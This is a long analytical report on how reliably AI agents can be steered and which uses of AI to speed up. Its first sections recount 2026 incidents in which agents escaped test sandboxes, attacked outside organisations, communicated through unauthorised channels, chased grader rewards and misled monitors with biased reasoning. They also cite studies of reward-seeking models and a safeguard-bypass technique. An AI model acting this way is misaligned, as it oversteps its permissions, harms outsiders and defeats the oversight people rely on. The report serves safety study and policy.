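Showing that an agent has a low violation rate takes many test runs. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. So after 300 runs without a violation, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, and the tests must resemble real use closely enough that the agent behaves the same way in both.

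Asking a model what it would do is quicker but can mislead. Järviniemi and his co-authors also replayed a real run in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack a software project unrelated to its exercise. They stopped the record just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work given to the model, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

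A chatbot's whole job is to answer questions, so a developer who tested these models only as chatbots would have concluded that steering worked.

### Why the same error costs more in an agent

A wrong answer from a chatbot does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it, so the reader is a check on every answer, though often a careless one. An agent's mistake takes effect directly, and the agent may take further steps based on it before anyone checks.

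Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step goes right with probability $p$ and a task needs $n$ steps, the chance that all of them go right is $p^n$:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that makes one mistake in every 100 answers is a good chatbot, but as an agent it would fail most tasks of 100 steps. To have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, the model would need a tenth of the error rate.

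The table overstates the effect of ordinary mistakes, because agents can notice and correct them. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable at each step. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, though the agents they reviewed are now old. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

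However, the calculation treats steps as independent, while steering failures tend to cluster. An agent might follow its instructions through 999 ordinary tasks and break them repeatedly in the one it cannot solve honestly. Since all copies of a model share its weaknesses, a thousand copies facing the same impossible task may all fail at once, even if the average failure rate is low.

### The incidents of 2026

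In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did run into impossible tasks during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents escaped from the test, as described earlier, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They shared information through an unauthorised channel, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI attributes the incident to cheating for higher scores, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In many cases the agents had found the required answer days earlier but continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

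Not every agent joined in. Some wrote that the activity was unethical and stopped, and others argued against particular tactics. Steering had therefore had some effect on the models, but it was too unreliable for a large group, where a few willing agents were enough for the activity to go ahead.

The test used fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products do. OpenAI later found that its production system prompt and harness could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it also means that much of the steering is outside the model, where an attacker who obtains the model can remove it and an employee can forget to switch it on.

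Anthropic's review in September covered four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such behaviour, and only about 9 million contained signs of internet access that called for a closer look, so the search does not show that the behaviour is extremely rare.

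Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but clearer evidence made little difference to Mythos 5 until it was unambiguous.

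The biased reasoning also affected monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

AISI had an incident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, under deliberately permissive conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In October, AISI (2026) published its investigation, which includes the replay and the 100 scenarios. The eight models attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider at very different rates:

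| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models attacked far less after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's attacked more with each generation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) ranks the OpenAI models in the same order.

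Both trends are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be taking an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the later models are better steered or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it took the victims to be fictional. Its actions still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

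GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5, mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back. Opus 5 mostly reasoned instead that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the exercise. A model that refrains only because it expects to fail may start attacking when it becomes more capable, which could partly explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

All of these are cybersecurity tests, in which somebody asked the model to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but its newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of its own replica, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that, on long, very hard tasks, developers could not yet rely on several leading models to stay within the limits of the job.

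### Training that favours the grader

A short delay might be enough if more training fixed these failures, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it would in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that acts on its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

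| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed would earn a reward. Testing both versions only with a grader known to reward honesty would have made the later one look more reliable, since it broke its promise in 9% of runs and the earlier one in 24%. Steering can therefore become more fragile even when test results improve.

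The o3 versions had no safety training, so they are not the models OpenAI's customers used, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Still, companies use this sort of training on tasks to turn language models into capable agents, so the work that makes longer autonomy possible may also weaken the steering it needs. Anthropic's findings are more hopeful, since biased reasoning did not become more common over its training runs and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. However, biased reasoning and reward-seeking are different faults, and the exercises might also teach a model what graders like. It would help if developers repeated the contrasting-beliefs test on models that have had their full safety training.

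### Building systems that do not act

Some researchers would avoid the problem by building powerful systems that are not agents. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and their co-authors (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting and goals of its own. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and do without the goals, and its only means of acting would be to answer questions. One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing all the theories by their probability:

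$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(\text{theory}_i)\, P(y \mid x, \text{theory}_i)$$

Such a system could also screen an agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each one would cause harm. Suppose it considers three theories of a situation, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0% under the first, 1% under the second and 40% under the third. The overall chance of harm is 4.2%. If the limit were 1%, the system would block the action, even though the most likely theory predicts no harm.

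The proposal suits an ordering strategy because scientists could use the system for research before anyone has learned to steer agents, and it would then serve as a defence once agents arrive. Its main weakness, which Bengio and Cohen concede, is that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. So the design needs controls on who uses it and how. In 2025 Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the system. Until the system matches leading models, nobody can say how much capability a developer would give up by choosing it.

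Mitchell and her colleagues object only to agents at the top of their scale of autonomy, which can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risk to people rises as people hand over more control, and that agents under some human control can keep most of the benefits. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely reported a massive Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

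The ban on fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and her colleagues proposed would be hard to apply, because agents may get past the limits set for them. OpenAI had intended its agents to stay isolated from the internet and from each other. Without anyone deciding to make them fully autonomous, the agents got past those limits and broke into the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their paper. At least while steering is unreliable, a ban on full autonomy therefore depends on how well the sandbox contains the agents.

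### What waiting would give up

Much of the benefit people hope for from AI depends on agents. A chatbot can suggest an experiment, but an agent might run a thousand simulated experiments overnight and use the results to choose the next thousand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, each year without capable agents would leave people to suffer or die from diseases that could have been cured. The loss is smaller where people or laboratory work already limit the pace. If an agent designs a drug in an hour but the trial takes four years, skipping a ten-minute human check saves little time.

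It is also hard to learn how to steer agents without having any to study. Amodei recalls that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. Mythos 5 supports his view, since what it said differed from what it did, and no test of a chatbot could have revealed the difference. This is a good argument for building agents to study them, but a weaker one for deploying them widely. AISI did most of its investigation with simulated tools and harmed nobody. But simulation has limits, as GPT-6 Astra's suspicions show, so developers would at some point need evidence from real use.

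Supporters of early deployment add that steering improves through use, because customers find failures that no tester imagined. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has now added one. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. Learning from failures works well when each failure is small, and it is how aircraft became safe. It would be reckless to learn this way about the failure that Amodei fears, in which a swarm of agents takes over the entire internet. He worries that a swarm could be capable of this within 6 to 12 months.

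Better steering can also make misuse more effective. If an attack needs 100 steps, raising the reliability of each from 99% to 99.9% increases the attacker's chance of success from 37% to 90%, just as it would for an honest user. Training a model to carry out any request faithfully helps an attacker, but training it to keep to its developer's limits hinders one. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also use the steering methods themselves, for example by subtracting the direction associated with refusing.

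But criminals often manage with unreliable tools. An attacker whose agent succeeds in 5% of attempts can try 100 targets and has a 99% chance of breaking into at least one, while a hospital could not use such an agent. Autonomy without reliable steering is therefore relatively more useful to attackers than to most legitimate users. The danger of misuse is a reason to keep highly steerable models away from people who would misuse them, but only a weak reason to develop autonomous agents before steering methods.

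### Widening permissions as evidence accumulates

A developer can give an agent narrow permissions and widen them as it performs well, which is a middle course between banning agents and releasing them freely. An agent might start by only reading information and proposing actions. After enough good proposals, it could make easily reversible changes, and later send messages or spend small sums. Access to critical systems would come last. Some plans also add a waiting period before a new model may do AI research.

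Requiring approval only for steps that affect the outside world preserves most of the time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, ten of which affect the outside world. At 30 seconds per approval, a person needs two and a half hours to approve every step, but five minutes to approve only those ten. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one harmful step goes through is 9.6% without review. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful steps reduces it to 2%. A tired reviewer who catches only 20% reduces it to 7.7%, which is a reason to request approval rarely.

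Reviewing proposals also produces the evidence needed for the next stage. Each time a person rejects a proposed action, the developer learns of an error the agent would have made with wider permissions, and this takes only the reviewer's time. Since the tasks are real, the agent has less reason to suspect a test. If the developer tolerates one serious error in 10,000 consequential actions, it would need about 30,000 such proposals without a serious error, which a popular product might collect in a day. If it tolerates only one in a million, it would need three million, too many for people to review carefully. Automated reviewers could handle that number, provided the agent's reasoning does not mislead them as it misled Anthropic's monitors.

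Widening an agent's permissions in stages relies on a weak assumption, that good behaviour with narrow permissions predicts good behaviour with wide ones. An agent without internet access, for example, has no opportunity to misuse it. The incidents of 2026 arose when agents got stuck on tasks and found workarounds. Before each widening, a developer should therefore test the agent with its new permissions in a simulated environment, on tasks it cannot complete within the rules. Even a long record of success on ordinary tasks would not show how the agent behaves when it is stuck. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw permissions quickly, which becomes harder once customers depend on the agent's work.

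New models complicate matters further because one model's record may not predict how another will behave. Opus 4.8 attacked outsiders in 8% of AISI's runs, while its more capable relative Mythos 5 did so in 60%. The record would be worth little if new models inherited their predecessors' permissions, but if each had to start again from reading and proposing, a company that releases one every few months might never get to grant much broader permissions. A shorter qualifying period seems defensible when a new model does at least as well as the old one on the tests that caught earlier failures, and a full one when it does worse or recognises the tests so often that nobody can tell how it compares.

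## Which uses of AI to speed up first

The same AI model can be used to build a forecasting service, a treaty verification tool or a program for breaking into banks, but each of these needs its own data, software and users before it works well. People can therefore bring some uses forward by months without waiting for better models.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a philosophy for choosing between technologies in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that people usually lose a great deal when technology is delayed, but he thought the direction of progress mattered too, and that pursuing profit would not automatically lead to the right one. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration,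 and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He traces the idea to differential technological development.

Buterin's main addition is political. He argues that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy, and his example is Switzerland, with its mountains. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or are protected by somebody who never gives up power. He therefore wants defences that work without a strong central authority, such as air filters in every building. A surveillance network that watched everyone to catch bioterrorists might also protect people, but it wouldn't qualify because whoever ran it could become the danger.

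He sorts defences into four areas: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. In computer security, reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, as when somebody steals from a digital wallet, but they often can't agree on whether a social media post is misleading. For disputed posts, he favours tools like Community Notes, which attaches corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

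Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) responds to the criticism he found most compelling, which is that if AI is three years from matching people and another three from far surpassing them, there isn't time to build all these defences, so people must also slow the dangerous technology. Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, largely accepts this for the case where AI risk is high and time is short. He proposes making users, and perhaps developers, legally liable for harm. If that isn't enough, he proposes building the means to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two.

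One of his liability proposals would speed up defence by making companies liable if an AI system hijacks their computers and uses them to cause a disaster. Companies would then have a reason to secure their equipment before anyone attacks it.

Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, but argues that the distinction is still useful, just as freedom is a useful idea even though people dispute what counts as freedom. This is a fair answer for air filters but a poor one for a general-purpose AI model, which can be used for almost anything, so there is good reason to apply his idea to particular uses of AI.

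### Tools for judgement and coordination

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes three groups of uses to speed up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt work at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

Tools in the first group help people anticipate problems and think clearly about them. A forecasting system with a long public record of accuracy might lead rival governments to expect the same outcomes, making it easier for them to agree on what to do. Other tools could check facts or help people with moral questions where a mistake might be catastrophic.

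The second group of uses helps people cooperate. Suppose one country would accept a pause of up to nine months in AI development, another wants at least six, and neither will reveal its limit for fear of weakening its position. An AI mediator could learn both limits in confidence and tell the two sides only that a deal is possible. AI inspectors might also verify an agreement without passing on the military or commercial secrets they see, provided both sides could trust the inspectors.

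Coordination tools can also be harmful, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge. They could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools that make promises binding could make threats binding too, so extortionists might race to commit themselves first. People might also commit permanently to choices they later regret. Forecasting and fact-checking therefore seem safer to speed up than tools for making commitments. Verification looks the most promising of the coordination tools because it constrains everyone who signs an agreement.

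The third group of uses targets specific dangers and includes automated safety research, better information security and systems that detect new pathogens. These could reduce risk more directly, but several use abilities that also help attackers or speed up AI development.

### How to bring a use forward

Developers of the forecasting system, for example, need good data, such as thousands of past questions and what people knew at the time. They also need a way to score the forecasts, which gives other developers a target and lets a training program improve the model automatically. They can also write software that has an existing model search the news, make several estimates and combine them. The next model may make that software obsolete, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.

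As AI does more of the research, progress on each use will depend increasingly on how much compute that use gets, so persuading a company to allocate compute to a use may speed it up more than writing code for it. If AI forecasts are good but no minister reads them, a clearer interface, a trusted provider or an official whose job is to use the forecasts might help more than a better model.

Companies will build the most profitable AI tools anyway, so outsiders may speed those up by only weeks or a few months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outsiders could speed up less profitable or less obvious tools by many months or even years.

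A few months can change which of two technologies arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 36 months, and its countermeasure is due in month 24. Bringing the countermeasure forward to month 18 changes the order only if the danger arrives between those dates, a probability of 6/36, or 17%. If faster progress halves both timelines, so that the danger arrives within 18 months and the countermeasure is due in month 12, bringing the countermeasure forward by the same six months has a 33% chance of changing the order.

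This overstates the advantage of acting when progress is fast, because the same progress may shrink the lead. If AI also builds the countermeasures, a project that would have saved six months might save three, and the probability is back to 17%. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that market competition may erase a lead within a year or two, and that later AI systems may make the early work trivial to repeat. Forethought therefore recommends uses that markets neglect, and work that AI will take over late, such as experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

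Speeding up one use of AI might also speed up AI in general. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for negotiation tools, which are peripheral to AI development, and possibly substantial for automated research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that about 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already focus on speeding up particular uses of AI. Their reasons apply most strongly to tools that nobody would otherwise build soon.

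### Automated safety research

The most contested use is having AI systems do safety research. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try very hard to make this work. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then help build even more capable ones. In the other, systems that are safe enough to use help people make stronger systems safe, measure how dangerous they are and hold back development when necessary. People can then use the stronger systems for the next round of safety work. If only the first loop gets faster, Carlsmith expects AI systems to become too capable to control, unless people restrain development for a long time.

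Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but not yet able to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. Developers would try to stay there as long as possible. He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would spend long enough in it to benefit.

Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking AI system might sabotage safety work but not capabilities work. And any system able to help enough might also be able to take over, in which case people would need to have aligned it already. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error". The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long warned about advanced AI, wanted to enhance human intelligence first and let the enhanced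 people solve alignment, a plan that would probably require a long global pause.

These objections are more serious for some tasks than for others. An AI system that searches a million transcripts for signs of cheating needs no internet access, and people can check a sample of its results. A system that designs the next model's training has far more opportunity to do harm, and its mistakes may not show until much later. Developers can therefore automate the first kind of task now without deciding whether they could ever trust a system with the second.

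The difficulty of judging safety research is a problem even if no AI system has aims of its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a fall in observed misbehaviour may mean that a system has become safer or that it has become better at hiding what it does. Safety researchers have to spend time working out which, while capability researchers can often just run a benchmark.

The earlier example, with a dangerous capability 60 months away and adequate safeguards 72 months away, shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes all the work ten times as fast except for checking results, which people still do at the old speed. If checking is 10% of capability research, that research takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19% as long, and the capability arrives in 11.4 months. If checking is half of safety research, that research takes 55% as long, and the safeguards arrive in 39.6 months. The gap grows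 from 12 months to about 28, even though AI speeds up both kinds of research.

If better tests reduced human checking from a half to a quarter of the work in safety research, the safeguards would arrive in 23.4 months and the gap would return to 12 months. So a funder who wants to automate safety research should probably start with ways to check it, such as models with planted faults that an automated researcher has to find.

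*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. They could test AI systems separately on tasks from each field and survey staff in both about how much time AI saves them. Randomised trials would give better evidence but take much more effort. If the surveys showed safety teams falling behind, a company could give them more compute before the gap grew.

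Carlsmith also worries that companies won't invest enough in automated safety research, and that some will use the idea as an excuse for building dangerous systems. A company that promises to let AI solve alignment later, but gives capability research ten times as much compute as safety research, is mostly running the first feedback loop. Such a promise would be easier to believe if the company committed a share of its compute to safety research in advance and let an auditor check that it was used that way.

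### A head start for computer defenders

Computer security is the clearest test so far of giving a dangerous capability to defenders first. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their software against AI attacks. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports about 150 participants, and Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* names Apple and Nvidia among them.

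On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a public release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

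A technique for getting around the safeguards soon led the US government to impose export controls, and the models returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Other techniques may still get around the safeguards.

Anthropic has kept two levels of access. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in November that anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards on Fable also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whoever sends it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor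 in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally strong. If so, Anthropic has made the model less restrictive for honest users without weakening its protection.

The defenders' lead over users of the public model lasted about two months, plus any time the safeguards have added since. Their lead over attackers using open models, which have no enforceable safeguards, was probably longer. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, so models comparable to Mythos Preview would have become openly available between August and November.

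AI-assisted attacks did increase at about that time. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September, with attackers combining automated tools and either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen at least sevenfold, though not all of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

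These dates fit a head start of about five months, but they don't show that the head start ended because open models had caught up with Mythos. The British centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers could have carried out such attacks with much weaker models.

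It is also hard to tell whether the head start helped. The centre saw attackers using familiar methods. This could be because defenders had used the head start to fix the flaws that only a very capable model could find, or because attackers never needed new flaws when so many organisations leave old ones unfixed. Comparing the flaws that Glasswing's members fixed with those that attackers later tried to use would help to distinguish the two explanations.

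Slow patching also reduces the benefit of a head start. If each monthly round of patching reaches half of the remaining machines, as in the earlier example, and defenders find flaws at a steady rate, an average of about 38% of machines are still exposed to each flaw when attackers catch up after two months. If attackers catch up after five months, the average is 19%, but the flaws found last have had only one round of patching.

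Who gets early access also matters. When Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, everyone who installs the update benefits, but a programme for large technology companies does little for a small hospital that runs 15-year-old software and has no security staff. Since most of the autumn's attacks exploited poor security practice, the most useful tools to speed up next may be those that find old software, install patches and correct weak settings for organisations like that hospital. Buterin's liability proposal would give such organisations a reason to use these tools.

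Restricted access also gives one company, working with one government, a say in who can defend themselves well. In polls Buterin once ran, large majorities preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to having it monopolised, whoever the monopolist was. A monopoly of a few months is much less worrying, but it stays that way only if the restrictions end or access steadily widens. Vetting users also doesn't control what the model itself does, and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests run by people who were supposed to have access to it.

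The head start was probably worth having, because it delayed the public release by only about two months and presumably made some important software safer.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A head start works best when defenders can fix a flaw soon after they find it. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, replacing a broken method can take years. Experts have to agree on a new standard, engineers have to build it into everything from browsers to bank cards, and some old devices can't be updated. Even after the replacement, messages that someone intercepted earlier stay exposed.

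In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found cryptographic weaknesses. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, a summary on the news site Digg, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies announced no pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

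There is a good case for the NSA's request. If researchers find a weakness before anyone has a replacement, they create a new danger, and a leak could expose hospitals and banks for years. A pause would give cryptographers time to prepare alternatives. But the NSA's job includes reading foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reasons to want few people to know about such findings.

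The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she calls for careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mainly delay the people most likely to report their discoveries.

Her argument is strong because secrecy can fail long before a replacement is ready. If one rival group has a 2% chance each month of finding the same weakness, it has a 70% chance of finding it within five years. With three such groups, the chance that at least one finds it is 97%.

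The companies could keep the details secret but warn people to stop using a particular method. A warning would show rivals where to look, but it would also let the replacement begin. Suppose replacing the method takes three years. If the companies first stay silent for two years, the work finishes in month 60, and a rival with a 2% monthly chance of finding the weakness will have had an average of 25 months to exploit it. If they issue a warning at once and this doubles the rival's chance to 4% a month, the work finishes in month 36 and the average exposure is 17 months, so the warning is better here. If no replacement exists yet, however, a warning helps only the rival, and silence is better until cryptographers have one.

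This suggests that AI systems that can find weaknesses in cryptographic methods should first examine proposed replacements, since a flaw in a method that nobody uses yet puts nobody at risk. They could then study methods that already have a tested replacement, and finally those that people depend on and cannot yet replace. Researchers can't follow this order perfectly, because an attack on one method may also work on another, and a company cannot decide what its rivals study. This order would still let cryptographers benefit from AI without a general pause.

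### When AI favours the defender

In software, the same ability to find flaws can help the attacker at one stage and the defender at another. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. The defender searches it first and fixes whatever it finds, and then an equally good attacker searches independently. If each of them finds a given flaw with probability $x$, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is

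$$1-\left[1-x(1-x)\right]^{100}$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker when both sides are poor at finding them, since an attacker needs only one, but help the defender when both sides are very good, because few flaws remain. The defender's advantage would be larger if both used the same model, since they would tend to find the same flaws and the defender would find them first. Carlsmith raises the more ambitious possibility that AI could prove large amounts of code secure, leaving attackers few flaws to find.

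AI tools that find software flaws help defenders only if people install the fixes. On an unpatched machine, an attacker can use every flaw it finds, so better tools always increase the risk. AI may make well-maintained systems safer while making neglected ones easier to break into. Defenders who write new code faster than anyone can check it will also keep adding flaws, even with excellent tools.

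### Why biology may differ from software

A software company can send a fix to a billion phones in a day, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach people. A pathogen also spreads on its own, so an attacker needs to succeed only once. According to *My techno-optimism*, someone can design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days, and an artificial plague may leave no sign of who made it.

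But attackers face obstacles in biology that they don't face in software. A hacker can try thousands of targets in an hour at almost no cost. Someone growing a virus may wait weeks to learn that an experiment has failed, and needs equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

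AI can help biological defenders in ways that give attackers little. It can screen orders for synthetic DNA, look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and speed up vaccine design. Screening is the quickest of these to put into use because a limited number of companies make DNA to order. Faster vaccine design helps less if trials and manufacturing still take most of the time. If AI cuts the design stage from 60 days to 5 but everything afterwards takes 240 days, people get the vaccine after 245 days instead of 300, only 18% sooner.

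Some defences work against any airborne pathogen, even one that nobody has identified yet. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If better ventilation and filters halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing. If rapid tests and masks then cut the remaining transmission by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. Filters also take years to install in schools, offices and trains, and AI is unlikely to shorten that time much. Governments therefore have more reason to start on them early than on defences that AI could soon design in an afternoon. In the meantime, the filters would protect people from influenza.

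## Whether to slow capabilities so that safety work can catch up

Bringing protective uses of AI forward does not delay dangerous capabilities, but Bostrom's strategy also includes delaying them. Its fourth premise, that the reduction in risk outweighs the drawbacks, is most doubtful when applied to delay. Slowing AI down also postpones cures and economic growth, and those who do it may fall behind rivals who continue.

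*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

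Suppose a company expects to finish a dangerous system in six months, but needs 18 months of research to make it safe. If AI assistants double the speed of that research, it will take nine months and finish three months after the system does. The company can close the gap by tripling the speed of safety research, or by doubling it and waiting three months. Without risk evaluation, it would not know that it had to do either. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing capabilities lowered the risk only from 75% to 51%, so speeding up safety work may well not be enough without also slowing capabilities somewhat.

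### When extra time is worth most

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. No leading company agreed to pause.

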